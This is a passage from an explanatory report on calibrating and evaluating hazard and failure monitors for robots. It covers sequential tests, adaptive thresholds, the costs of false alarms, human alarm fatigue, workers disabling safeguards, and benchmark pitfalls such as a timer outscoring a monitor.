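Sequential tests are a more systematic way to balance evidence against delay. The best known is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which factories have used for quality control since the 1950s. After each decision, the monitor adds the new score to a running total and subtracts a fixed allowance. If the total falls below zero, the monitor resets it to zero, and if the total exceeds a limit, the monitor raises an alarm.

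Suppose normal scores average 0.2, the allowance is 0.4 and the limit is 1. A single score of 0.9 raises the total to 0.5, and normal scores bring it back to zero within three steps. But if the scores stay at 0.7, the total climbs through 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 to 1.2, which sets off the alarm at the fourth step.

Conformal prediction limits the share of episodes with a false alarm, whereas CUSUM controls the average time between false alarms. CUSUM therefore suits a robot that runs all day without clear starts and ends. In the standard form of the test, each step adds to a running total the logarithm of how many times more likely the new score is during a developing hazard than during safe operation. If the steps are independent, an alarm threshold of h gives an average of at least eʰ decisions between false alarms.

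At one decision per second, an eight-hour shift has 28,800 decisions, so getting one false alarm per shift requires a threshold h of about 10.3. If a developing hazard adds 2 to the total at each step on average, the alarm comes after about five seconds. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 2.3 to h, which delays the alarm by a little over one second. That extra delay is acceptable when a pot is slowly boiling over, but even five seconds is too long when a child will reach the pot's path in three. Another limitation is that successive scores on a robot are rarely independent.

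### When conditions change

All these thresholds depend on the future resembling the calibration episodes. In a home, the light changes, somebody bumps the camera, the gripper pads wear down, and the manufacturer updates the policy. One response is to keep adjusting the threshold while the robot works.

*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, November 2026) describes a monitor whose alarm threshold changes after each successful episode. The threshold rises by 0.045 if the monitor raised an alarm and falls by 0.005 if it did not. One false alarm therefore offsets nine successes without an alarm, which steers the false-alarm rate toward 10%. After every episode, successful or not, the monitor also refits the last layer of its network to the outcomes so far.

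The threshold rule guarantees that after N successes, the overall false-alarm rate is within 21/N of the target, even if the episodes don't resemble each other. For a 10% target, the rate is between about 8% and 12% after 1,000 successes, or 20 days at 50 a day. For a target of 1 in 10,000, with the same step size, it would take 210,000 successes, or more than 11 years, just to bring the possible error down to the size of the target.

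Jadhav and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated tabletop tasks. Each test began with 200 normal episodes, followed by blocks of 60 episodes with a change such as dimmer light, recolored objects, a shifted camera or worn fingers. The monitor received no signal when conditions changed. Across six sets of tasks, it raised false alarms in 8.2 to 8.9% of successful episodes, compared with 8.2 to 23.2% for SAFE with its fixed band.

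When the light and the objects changed together, the false-alarm rate rose to between 19 and 37%. In those blocks, 45 to 78% of the episodes failed, which left few successes for adjusting the threshold. With 78% failing, a block of 60 episodes contains only about 13 successes, too few for the 21/N limit to rule out any false-alarm rate. A version that adjusted its threshold but not its network had a somewhat lower rate, 14 to 28%, so continuing to train the network seems to have made false alarms more common in these conditions.

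Adjusting the threshold also can't help if failing episodes no longer score higher than successful ones. In 434 recorded runs of real SO-101 arms, a monitor's AUROC after a change of task or policy was only 54% without learning and 66% with it. Before the change, however, learning lowered the AUROC from 62% to 56%. Each real monitor had only five calibration episodes, too few for a 10% false-alarm target, so the experiment gives no false-alarm rate for real robots.

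### How a monitor goes quiet

Jadhav and colleagues also tried adjusting the threshold after every episode, including failures. The false-alarm rate dropped to 0.5%, but the share of failures that triggered an alarm fell from 94% to 29%.

This happens because the rule now sets the threshold so that 10% of all episodes trigger an alarm. If a third of the episodes fail and the monitor catches nearly all of them, more than 30% of episodes trigger alarms. The rule counts the excess as false alarms and raises the threshold until only 10% of episodes trigger one, which suppresses most of the correct alarms. The measured rates fit this explanation, since 29% of the failed third plus 0.5% of the rest is about 10% of all episodes.

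Physical hazards are much rarer than failures, so they would raise the threshold less. But a monitor that learns from task outcomes can stop raising alarms about them for another reason. If the robot carries soup over the child's head and delivers it successfully, the rule counts a correct alarm as false and raises the threshold. Applying the rule also requires knowing how each episode would have ended. The researchers could see this because the alarms in these tests never stopped an episode.

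People can check the alarms instead. In *ALFred* (Yao, Noghre and colleagues, 2025), reviewers correct the alarms of a surveillance-camera monitor when it moves to a new place. The method builds a test set from the checked examples, half normal and half abnormal, and sets the threshold where the false-alarm rate equals the miss rate. This adapts the threshold to each location, but it gives both error rates equal weight. If both rates were 10% and one case in 1,000 were hazardous, fewer than 1% of alarms would be true. The reviewers also see only what the monitor flagged, so a hazard it missed can enter its training data as normal behavior.

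### Calibrating on altered scenes

A team can also prepare for changes in conditions before deploying the robot. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) added distracting objects to scenes, reworded the instructions and ran the policy again. They used these extra episodes to train a SAFE-style monitor and set its threshold. They tested the monitor in simulation and on a real Franka arm, with further changes such as new objects, new tasks and different lighting.

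The table gives the F1 score, averaged over false-alarm targets from 10 to 90% and 30 repetitions.

| Policy and setting | SAFE | SAFECAST | Always raising an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 71% | 75% | 53% |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 86% | 87% | 83% |
| π0, real arm | 41% | 54% | 73% |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 75% | 81% | 77% |

SAFECAST improved on SAFE in all four settings, most clearly with π0 on the real arm. In that setting, however, raising an alarm in every episode would have scored even higher, because failures were so common that false alarms barely lowered the F1 score. Most of the targets in the average are also far too high for a home.

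At low targets, adding altered scenes to the calibration data can make the monitor miss more. With OpenVLA and a 2% target, using the new episodes only for calibration lowered the F1 score from 84% to 73%. This is probably because safe episodes in cluttered scenes have higher peaks, which raise the threshold for every scene.

Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not restore the formal guarantee, which would require the calibration set to have the same mix of clutter and rewording as the home. When they pooled all the changes they had devised, including different lighting and table textures, the monitor generally did worse than with distracting objects and reworded instructions alone.

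## Deciding what an alarm triggers and what false alarms cost

Every method of setting a threshold starts from a target that designers have to choose, such as false alarms in 10% of safe episodes. The right target depends on what the robot does when an alarm sounds. A household can tolerate far more false alarms if each one only slows the arm for a second than if each one stops the robot mid-task until somebody restarts it.

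### What the robot can do

| Response | When it helps | Cost of a false alarm | How it can cause harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | The danger is uncertain or still some way off | A second or two | The robot may still reach the person |
| Pause and hold still | The danger lies in the next movement | Several seconds | The robot may freeze in a bad position |
| Retreat | The way back is clear | Several seconds and some lost progress | The arm can hit something behind it |
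| Set the load down and stop | There is time, and a free surface nearby | A minute or more | The robot has to keep moving first |
| Cut the power | The motors are out of control | A restart, perhaps repairs | A balancing robot falls, and some grippers let go |
| Ask a person | The scene is already stable | Somebody's attention | The answer comes too late |

A pause is enough if the pot is still over the stove when the child starts running, but it leaves hot soup over her head if the pot is already above her, and it won't stop a pot that is slipping. Retreating also has risks, since a retreat or a protective stop started two of the hazards that remained in the *WAtcher* trials. Asking a person takes longer. If someone needs ten seconds to look at a screen and answer, and the child is three seconds from the pot's path, the robot has to make the scene safe before asking.

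Cutting the power usually makes a fixed arm safe because brakes lock its joints, but it makes a two-legged humanoid fall over. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that the fall may be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop. A robot 1.7 meters tall can hit anyone within about 1.7 meters as it topples, including people who were in no danger before. Agility's powered emergency stop for Digit, described earlier, is meant to prevent such a fall.

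Robotics and Automation News (2026) describes a Chinese standard for humanoids that requires a safe default, such as freezing or slowly lowering the arms, when the robot loses its connection or encounters an unfamiliar situation. This rule is hard to follow because a robot in mid-step may have to finish the step to stay upright, and a robot that froze at every unfamiliar sight would also freeze at harmless ones, such as a new striped tablecloth.

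Agility's newest humanoid, the Digit 5, unveiled in September, has a wider choice of responses. Earlier Digits had to work behind barriers, but this one detects people nearby and can stop or sit down to avoid a collision, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). It also signals with lights and sounds before it moves. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees when somebody comes around a corner. In other situations it steps aside or stands still.

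Kneeling makes sense for a robot that would otherwise have to keep balancing. It lowers the robot's center of mass and puts more of its body on the floor, so it has a shorter distance to fall. But the robot needs time to get down, may be holding a load of up to 50 pounds, and does no work while it kneels. If 30 people an hour walked past and the robot knelt for 20 seconds each time, it would lose ten minutes of every hour. Nobody can tell from a promotional video how often the robot kneels for a passing cart.

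Agility plans to ship the Digit 5 in 2027. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that a partner company, FORT Robotics, is contributing a hand-held pendant that lets a supervisor stop a robot at once. A supervisor who is watching can use the pendant when the robot's own sensors miss a hazard.

### When a response is worth its cost

Suppose that, given everything the monitor has observed, the chance of a hazard is p. Let C be the cost of responding when there was no hazard, and B the harm that the response averts when there was one, after subtracting the cost of the response itself. A robot that responds gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p. Responding is worthwhile on average if

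pB > (1 − p)C

Moving the terms with p to one side gives p(B + C) > C, or

p > C/(C + B)

The first inequality also limits how many false alarms one true alarm can justify, because it requires the ratio of false to true alarms, (1 − p)/p, to stay below B/C.

In the kitchen, a needless stop might cost $5, because the robot sets the pot down and somebody has to walk over and restart it. The prices below are made up.

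| What the stop averts | B | Act when the chance exceeds | False alarms that one true alarm can pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A severe burn | $50,000 | 0.01% | 10,000 |
| A broken pot and a floor to clean | $50 | 9% | 10 |
| A spoiled serving of soup | $5 | 50% | 1 |
| Two minutes on a task that would have failed anyway | $0.50 | 91% | 0.1 |

Any threshold for stopping the robot implies a judgment about how bad a burned child is compared with a needless stop, even if the comparison is uncomfortable. A designer who lets the robot stop only when the chance of a hazard is above 50% is treating the harm as no worse than a needless stop.

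The top row overstates B for most hazards, because most of them injure nobody and no response always works. If one hazard in 100 would cause the burn and stopping prevents half of these burns, B falls to $250, which covers the cost of only 50 false alarms. When one decision in 1,000 is hazardous, the example monitor from the base-rate section raises about 87 false alarms per true one, so stopping at every alarm would cost more than it saves. If a pause costing 10 cents averted as much harm, B would cover 2,500 false alarms, and the same monitor would be worth using. The response can also cause harm itself, which raises C. If one needless stop in 10,000 spills soup on someone and causes a $50,000 burn, that adds an average of $5 to the cost of each needless stop, doubling it.

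The rule compares responding with not responding, but leaves out a third option, switching the robot off. Suppose that one decision in 100,000 is hazardous and every hazard would cause a severe burn. The monitor would raise 8,757 false alarms per true one, costing about $43,800 to avert a $50,000 injury, so the rule favors stopping every time. At one decision a second, though, the needless stops would cost about $1,460 an hour, and a robot that needs that much protection should be switched off.

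### Testing whether an alarm was worth acting on

Tests of monitors seldom measure either cost. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect of acting on an alarm by restarting simulated attempts from the same moment with different responses. The experiments ran two VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on tabletop tasks, mostly in altered scenes. Every 8 or 10 steps, the program saved the complete state of the simulator and the policy. It could later restart the attempt from that state, with small random disturbances to the arm so that the outcome could differ. The 1,562 original attempts produced 128,340 restarts. In 3,000 check runs, the restored robot repeated its recorded joint movements exactly.

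The researchers tried two responses from the saved states. In the first, the policy carried on. In the second, a fixed script froze the arm for 8 steps. If the gripper had been closed, the script lowered the arm and opened the gripper. It then pulled the arm back and returned control to the policy. The researchers call a state recoverable if a response gives at least a 50% chance of finishing the task in the time left. They estimate that chance cautiously, so two successes in four restarts are not enough to count a state as recoverable.

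| Policy and conditions | Failed attempts | With a recoverable state if the policy carries on | With a recoverable state if the script runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, altered scenes | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| π0.5, altered scenes | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, moderate noise in its movements | 51 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, stronger noise | 87 | 51 | 41 |

The script more than doubled the number of recoverable failures in the first row and reduced it in the last two. An alarm that sounds at the same moment can therefore be useful with one response and useless or harmful with another. In the first row, neither response could recover 32 of the 66 failures from any saved state. Where recovery was possible, the last chance came early, at a median of step 44 of 220 if the policy carried on and step 64 with the script.

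When the policy carried on, every real monitor raised more than half of its alarms after the last recoverable state. With OpenVLA-OFT, an alarm at a random moment would also have come too late about 73% of the time. Often, the robot could no longer recover by the time there was much to detect.

### The false-alarm rate that breaks even

Another response is to give up the attempt, reset the scene and start again. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues worked out the cost of this from ordinary records. They measure costs in resets and set the price of time so that a typical successful attempt costs a tenth of a reset. Acting on alarms beats never intervening only if the false-alarm rate per successful attempt stays below

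f* = p/(1 − p) × d × c × (Tf − td) / (1 + c × (tfa − Ts) + Cnever)

The values below are for OpenVLA-OFT in altered scenes. The monitor measures the time since the gripper last moved more than a centimeter between two saved states.

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share of attempts that fail | 13.7% |
| d | Share of failures that raise an alarm | 87.9% |
| c | Cost of one time step | 0.00103 resets |
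| Tf | Length of a failed attempt | 220 steps |
| td | Average time of an alarm in a failed attempt | Step 133 |
| tfa | Average time of a false alarm | Step 61.9 |
| Ts | Average length that the falsely interrupted attempts would have had | 116 steps |
| Cnever | Average cost of completing a task without a monitor, including retries | 0.297 resets |

Stopping a failing attempt at step 133 saves 87 steps, worth 0.090 resets. It doesn't save the reset itself, because the robot would have to start again after running out of time anyway. A false alarm costs a reset that nobody needed, plus 0.297 for the new attempt, minus the 54 steps that the interrupted attempt no longer takes. That comes to 1.241 resets. The odds of failure are 0.159, so

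f* = 0.159 × 0.879 × 0.090 / 1.241 = 1.01%

The researchers had chosen the monitor's threshold to give 5% false alarms on one set of attempts. On new attempts the rate was 7.25%, about seven times the break-even rate. Each completed task required 0.084 more resets than without a monitor, an increase of 28% (95% interval 0.029 to 0.139 resets). With π0.5, the same kind of monitor would have broken even at a false-alarm rate of 0.45%, but its actual rate was 7.04%.

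The formula is the cost rule applied to a whole set of attempts. With B at 0.090 resets and C at 1.241, a reset is worthwhile only if the chance of failure exceeds 93%. About 66% of this monitor's alarms were correct, which is far too low here, though it would be excellent for a kitchen hazard monitor.

A detector that recognized every failure at the first step would save all 220 steps, or 0.227 resets per failure. False alarms would still outweigh that saving if they occurred in more than 2.8 to 3.3% of successful attempts with OpenVLA-OFT, or 2.0 to 2.4% with π0.5. The exact limit depends on when the false alarms occur.

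None of the monitors that Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested showed a clear saving in the two main settings. A SAFE-style monitor ranked failures well, but its false-alarm rate was 26.5% at a threshold meant to give 5%. Responding to alarms with a recovery script instead of a reset reduced the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but still produced no clear saving. When the researchers chose thresholds to minimize cost, five of eight combinations of monitor and response never raised an alarm on the test attempts. Monitors did better where failures were common. In one setting where 34% of attempts failed, the SAFE-style monitor saved up to 0.043 resets per task.

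Across various monitors and test sets, the monitors came out ahead in 61 of 75 comparisons on the usual measures of detection and timing, but on the cost measure they never beat doing nothing in 15 comparisons. These comparisons overlap, so the totals overstate the evidence. One reason for the gap is that every failed attempt lasted the full 220 steps, so a score that only counted elapsed steps separated failures from successes perfectly, with an AUROC of 100%. When the researchers limited the progress monitor to an early part of each attempt, its AUROC fell from 98% to 64%.

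### Adding injuries to the formula

All 262 failures in *RESCUE* were timeouts, which wasted time. The cost model includes no broken dishes or burns, so its break-even false-alarm rate is only 1.0%. Suppose a reset costs $5, and one in 10,000 of the failures that the monitor catches would otherwise have ended in a $50,000 burn. Stopping would then avert an average of $5 in harm per detected failure, equal to the cost of one reset. The saving per detected failure would rise from 0.090 to 1.090 resets, and the break-even rate would rise to 12.3%. The monitor with a 7.25% false-alarm rate would then be worth using.

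This calculation assumes that the alarm comes before the burn and that the reset hurts nobody. The first assumption is doubtful for an alarm that sounds 60% of the way through the attempt. Like the failure monitors described earlier, the formula also counts every successful attempt as safe. To use it for hazards, designers have to replace p, the share of failures, with the usually much smaller share of attempts that contain a hazard.

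### How people respond to false alarms

If a person has to act on the alarms, the hundredth false alarm can do more harm than the first, because it affects how that person treats the next real one. The discussion so far has left this out by treating all false alarms as equally harmful. Psychologists distinguish compliance, acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, doing other work while the alarm is silent. In principle, false alarms should weaken compliance and missed hazards should weaken reliance.

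Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students in four groups. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a hard-to-read gauge, and had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range. Three of the groups had an alarm to help. The 80 scored trials lasted 30 seconds each, and the gauge left its safe range in half of them.

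| Alarm | True alarms | False alarms | Misses | Time to respond after a true alarm | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.91 s (no alarm) | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| Many false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.69 s | 2.04 |
| Many misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.37 s | 2.61 |

The last column shows how well the students told real failures from normal readings, and higher is better. Students whose alarm gave many false warnings did worse than students with no alarm. They also steered less accurately than the group with the perfect alarm, even while their alarm was silent, so the false alarms had weakened reliance as well as compliance. Misses weakened only reliance, since students reacted to an alarm that often missed failures as fast as they did to a perfect one.

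The students who had many false alarms still reported a failure after 93% of true alarms, compared with 96% for the perfect alarm, but after only 35% of false ones. Apparently they had learned to check the gauge before pressing the key. This was sensible, but it took an extra 1.3 seconds. At the closing speed of 2.6 m/s in the braking example, the robot and the person would come 3.3 meters closer in that time.

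Each group had only eight students, who knew in advance which kind of error to expect. The worst alarm they used was also right 56% of the time, far more often than a household robot's would be. Hospitals are closer to the household case. Their patient monitors sound so often when no action is needed that staff call the result alarm fatigue.

### Evidence against a simple cry-wolf effect

If people generally ignored alarms after earlier false ones, as the villagers do in the fable of the boy who cried wolf, raising the threshold would win back their trust. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested this with a game in which students decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000. The cost rule sets the threshold for salting at a 20% chance of freezing,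 because a needless treatment wastes $1,000 and a useful one saves $4,000.

LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, reports results for the 354 students included in the analysis. The students received advice from a computer aid whose threshold differed between groups. Of the 60 nights, 18 were freezing. A compliance score of 1.00 means that the advice did not influence decisions.

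| Aid advises salt when the chance of freezing reaches | Nights with advice to salt | Needless advice | Freezing nights missed | Trust, from 1 to 6 | Compliance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | 2.3 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | 2.6 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | 2.7 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | 2.8 | 1.00 |

Trust rose as needless advice became rarer, consistent with the fable, but compliance was lowest with the aid that gave the least needless advice, perhaps because that aid missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights. Among students who saw only the advice, raising the threshold from 20% to 30% did not significantly change trust, compliance or the quality of decisions.

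Students did better when they saw the chance of freezing as well as the aid's advice. They followed the advice more often, and with the aid set at 20%, their average expected cost per night fell from $1,050 to $991. Perfect use of the advice would have cost $920, so showing the probability achieved nearly half of the possible reduction.

In every group, between 53% and 68% of the advice to salt was needless, so the experiment can't show what happens when 99% of alarms are false. Some evidence from the same research also supports the fable. In an earlier version of the game, about 60% of the aid's recommendations to salt were needless, and students followed its advice for an average of three nights before abandoning it.

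Evidence from real emergencies is just as mixed. LeClerc cites research on hurricanes in which most people who had evacuated needlessly said they would leave again. But Nautilus reports that in the town of Carnation, the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time the alarm sounded and found that nobody else was coming. LeClerc also mentions a study that linked tolerance of false alarms to recognizing what caused them. People can see that a hurricane was real but turned aside. A robot could similarly explain its alarm by saying "child near the stove" instead of beeping, so that a parent who finds the child two steps outside the danger zone would know why the arm had stopped.

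### Disabling the safeguard

People who find a safeguard annoying can also switch it off. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, from Germany's accident insurers, reports a survey of 839 people, mostly workplace-safety specialists, conducted between 2020 and 2022. On average, they estimated that workers disabled safeguards temporarily on 17% of machines and permanently on another 10%. About a quarter said this had caused an accident in a company they worked for or supervised. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) estimates that disabled safeguards cause roughly 10,000 injuries a year.

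Earlier figures were higher. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, surveyed about 1,000 specialists and examined some 200 machines. According to DGUV, the specialists estimated that at least 37% of stationary industrial machines were affected by bypassing. Bypassing may have become less common since then, as 57% of respondents to the later survey believed, but the two surveys may not have covered comparable workplaces.

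In the later survey, respondents reported that workers disabled some kinds of safeguard far more often than others. 45% said that workers frequently or permanently disabled movable guards, such as doors that stop the machine when opened. Only 15% said this of devices such as light barriers and pressure-sensitive mats, and DGUV attributes the difference to people finding these devices less of a hindrance. A monitor that stops the robot only when someone is in danger should hinder people even less, but one that raises a false alarm every few minutes would repeatedly interrupt their work, as a guard door would if it kept swinging open.

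Workers most often disabled safeguards while finding and clearing faults (named by 63% of respondents), followed by setup and repair. Managers also had a strong influence. Half of the respondents knew of a case where a superior was aware of a disabled safeguard. In companies where managers tolerated the practice, 37% of respondents reported an accident, compared with 18% elsewhere.

These are estimates from people the insurers reached through trade fairs, seminars and social media, and the survey did not ask about false alarms. But workers disable guards because the guards slow them down. False alarms also slow people down, so people may disable a monitor for the same reason, and a household has no safety officer to notice.

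C should include the risk that someone switches the monitor off. Suppose a monitor averts $500 of harm a year and would otherwise stay in use for three more years. If each needless stop raises the chance that the family disables it by one in 1,000, that stop has an expected cost of $1.50 in lost protection, fifteen times the 10-cent cost of the pause itself.

### Alarms in grades

The cost rule often favors acting on a tiny chance of injury, but people respond best to alarms that are usually right. Graded alarms are meant to satisfy both by using automatic responses that cause little disruption at low risk and calling a person only at high risk. HD-Guard's three levels follow this idea. The thresholds come from applying the cost rule to each step up in severity. In this made-up example, a kitchen hazard causes $500 of harm on average.

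| Response | Cost if needless | Harm averted per hazard | Use it when the chance exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | $0.02 | $200 | 0.01% |
| Pause | $0.10 | $350 | 0.05% |
| Set the pot down and call someone | $2.00 | $450 | 1.9% |

Going from a pause to a call averts another $100 and costs another $1.90, so the call is worthwhile when the probability of a hazard is above 1.90/(1.90 + 100), or 1.9%. At that threshold, a parent would get about 50 needless calls per real hazard and would probably soon stop responding. If the designers price a needless call at $25 to allow for this, the threshold rises to about 20%, or four needless calls per real one. The robot can still slow down and pause at the lower levels without disturbing anyone.

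The example monitor shows how much the base rate limits these choices. If one decision in 1,000 is hazardous, an alarm raises the chance of a hazard to 1.1%, which justifies a pause but not a call. At one in 100,000, the chance after an alarm is only 0.011%, which barely justifies slowing down.

Showing people the grade as well as acting on it may help them decide how fast to react. In the road-salting game, students made better decisions when they saw a probability next to the advice, but those probabilities came from real weather forecasts with a good record. A robot's scores would have to be shown to be as reliable, which is difficult for low scores. At a true risk of 0.05%, a team would need about 20,000 decisions with that score to observe ten hazards.

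## Testing a monitor before and during use

An alarm can justify a pause or a call only if the monitor's error rates are low enough where the robot works. Published scores are a poor guide to those rates because most come from test sets in which hazards or failures are common, and some reward a monitor simply for waiting. Before relying on a monitor, a team has to use the published scores to estimate error rates for its own kitchen or factory, then check those estimates on its own robot.

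### Scores that ignore the base rate

As the earlier base-rate examples showed, a monitor's precision can fall sharply when hazards become rarer, even though its balanced accuracy stays the same. In *Performance metrics in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) checked whether 22 common measures depend on the base rate and found that half, including balanced accuracy, don't. AUROC, which they treat separately, doesn't depend on it either.

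A precision figure measured in one setting therefore can't be assumed to hold in another. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports a test, outside robotics, of one detector on three datasets. In two, real events made up 100% and 82% of the cases, and the detector's precision averaged 95.5%. In the third, only 10.5% of the cases were real events, and precision fell to 18.3%. The precision predicted by Bayes' rule was 17.7%, but that calculation used the detection rate measured on the third dataset. A team with no labeled cases from its new setting might not predict precision as closely.

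*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) argues that AUROC is not misleading when events are rare, because it measures only how well the scores separate events from non-events. That is fair, and it makes AUROC useful for comparing two monitors' scores. But someone who works beside the robot hears the alarms from one threshold at one base rate, and AUROC doesn't show what share of those alarms are false. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a paper on software that looks for early cancer in the esophagus, warns that even balanced accuracy can make a system look more useful than it is.

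An operator needs other figures: the precision at the expected base rate, the number of false alarms per hour of ordinary work, the share of separate hazards that the monitor catches, and the lead time that remains after all delays. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) set surveillance-video detectors to catch 90% of anomalous frames and found a median of about 31,931 false alarms an hour at 10 frames a second. An hour has only 36,000 frames at that speed, so the paper apparently counts each flagged frame as an alarm, and the detectors flagged about 89% of the normal frames. When the detectors were tested on a different dataset from the one used in training, the median was 32,456, about the same as the 32,400 that random scores would give.

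### Counting each hazard once

A count of flagged frames doesn't show how often anyone is interrupted. Suppose a camera records a kitchen for an hour at 10 frames a second, and five hazards occur. Before one of them, a warning would be useful for 5 seconds, or 50 frames. Before each of the other four, it would be useful for half a second, or 5 frames. Two made-up monitors watch the same hour:

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
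|---|---|---|
| Useful frames with an alarm, out of 70 | 50 | 5 |
| Hazards with a useful warning, out of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Safe frames with an alarm | 360 | 360 |
| Separate false alarms | 1 | 360 |

Monitor A misses four of the five hazards, yet its per-frame detection rate is ten times as high as Monitor B's. Both monitors have a false-alarm rate of 1% per frame, but Monitor A's false alarms come in one 36-second burst, while Monitor B's interrupt the robot every ten seconds.

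Research on video anomalies nearly always scores models frame by frame. *Look Inside Each Video* (2026) surveyed 113 papers and found that 112 report AUROC or average precision calculated over frames, while only 8 report an event-level version of average precision. This choice affects how well a model appears to perform. In *From Frames to Events* (2026), every model tested on the NWPU Campus videos had a frame-level AUROC above 61%, but fewer than 10% of the events they reported matched a real one.

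One scoring rule counts an alarm as a match only if the alarm and the real event overlap for at least 20% of the time they cover together. If the real event lasts from 10 to 20 seconds and the alarm from 18 to 28, they share 2 of 18 seconds, or 11%, which is too little. This rule suits surveillance but not anticipation. An alarm from 6 to 9 seconds gives a robot time to stop before the event, but it fails the rule because it doesn't overlap with the event. For a robot, an alarm should count as true if it starts within the useful period before a hazard.

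In *Street Scene*, Ramachandra and Jones propose counting an event as detected if the program marks roughly the right part of the picture in at least 10% of the event's frames. Every marked region that matches no event is a false positive. The usual frame-level rule gives credit even if the program marks the wrong part of the picture. Ramachandra and Jones still count false positives per frame, and their summary score covers rates of up to one per frame, which at their 15 frames a second is up to 54,000 false regions an hour. A robotics team could keep their rule for events but count false alarms by the hour.

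### A clock that outscores a monitor

Counting whole episodes avoids the problem with frames, but it can reward a monitor that only tracks elapsed time. In many robot benchmarks, an attempt ends as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failing attempt continues until the time limit. Suppose a robot usually delivers the soup within 30 seconds and the time limit is 60. A timer set to 35 seconds would ring in every failed attempt and in few successful ones. It would score very well as a failure monitor, although it could not detect a danger to the child.

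Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *EgoOddball*, built such a timer and compared it with FIPER, the monitor that checks for unfamiliar scenes and indecisive actions. The timer has no sensors, and its score is the number of steps so far. They used FIPER's own procedure to smooth the timer's scores, calibrate its thresholds and choose its settings. On PushT, the task of pushing a T-shaped object into place, the timer's balanced accuracy was 97.1%, compared with 71.2% for FIPER.

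Every failed attempt at PushT ran to the 38-step limit, so the clock caught all of them. The clock also raised false alarms in 5.9% of the successful attempts. FIPER caught 98.3% of the failures but raised false alarms in 55.9% of the successes. The table gives results for all five FIPER tasks, including a time-weighted score that gives more credit for early alarms.

| Task | Balanced accuracy, FIPER | Balanced accuracy, clock | Time-weighted, FIPER | Time-weighted, clock |
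|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 66.1% | 72.6% | 54.2% | 51.1% |
| Stacking blocks | 73.2% | 50.0% | 61.7% | 50.0% |
| PushT | 71.2% | 97.1% | 55.4% | 52.5% |
| Folding a rope | 85.0% | 85.0% | 67.6% | 49.8% |
| Pushing a chair | 96.9% | 100% | 83.6% | 83.3% |

The clock matched or beat FIPER's balanced accuracy on four of the five tasks. On the stacking task, its calibrated threshold was so high that it never raised an alarm. A monitor may legitimately use elapsed time, since the robot can measure how long it has been working, but it is a mistake to credit a camera or a neural network with a score that elapsed time alone could produce.

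Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, who had seen the same effect in *RESCUE*, also calculated how stopping the robot at a fixed time would affect the number of resets. Compared with never intervening, a rule that used no sensors and ended every attempt at step 168 of 220 required 0.004 more resets per completed task, a difference that could be due to chance. The monitor that tracked the gripper's progress required 0.084 more.

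### The highest score a clock can reach

Li and colleagues derive a formula for the best balanced accuracy that any clock can have on a given set of episodes:

ceiling = ½ × (1 + D)

D is the largest value, at any step, of the share of successful episodes that have ended minus the share of failed episodes that have ended. Suppose five successful episodes last 10, 12, 15, 18 and 30 steps, and five failed ones last 25, 30, 30, 30 and 30.

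| Step | Successes ended | Failures ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 40% | 0% | 0.4 |
| 18 | 80% | 0% | 0.8 |
| 25 | 80% | 20% | 0.6 |
| 30 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Here D is 0.8 and the ceiling is 90%. A clock reaches that ceiling by raising an alarm in every episode that lasts longer than 18 steps. It catches all five failures and raises one false alarm in five successes, so it classifies 100% of failures and 80% of successes correctly, an average of 90%.

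The calculation needs only the length and outcome of each episode, so a reader can do it without running the monitor. Li and colleagues did it for 25 sets of episodes released with FIPER, Sentinel and SAFE. The ceiling was at least 76% in 21 of them. In the other four, most successful episodes also ran to the time limit. In one of those four, recorded on a real WidowX arm, every episode lasted 50 steps, so a clock could do no better than 50%.

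A high ceiling doesn't prove that a monitor relies on time. It shows how much of the monitor's score time alone could explain.

### Comparing episodes at the same moment

An evaluator can remove the clock's advantage by choosing a fixed moment, such as a quarter of the time limit, and keeping only the episodes still running then. The monitor is scored on whether it has raised an alarm by that moment. The clock shows the same time in all these episodes, so its balanced accuracy is exactly 50%. In the example above, the episodes still running after step 12 include three that later succeed and five that later fail. Li and colleagues require at least five of each, so they would not score this case.

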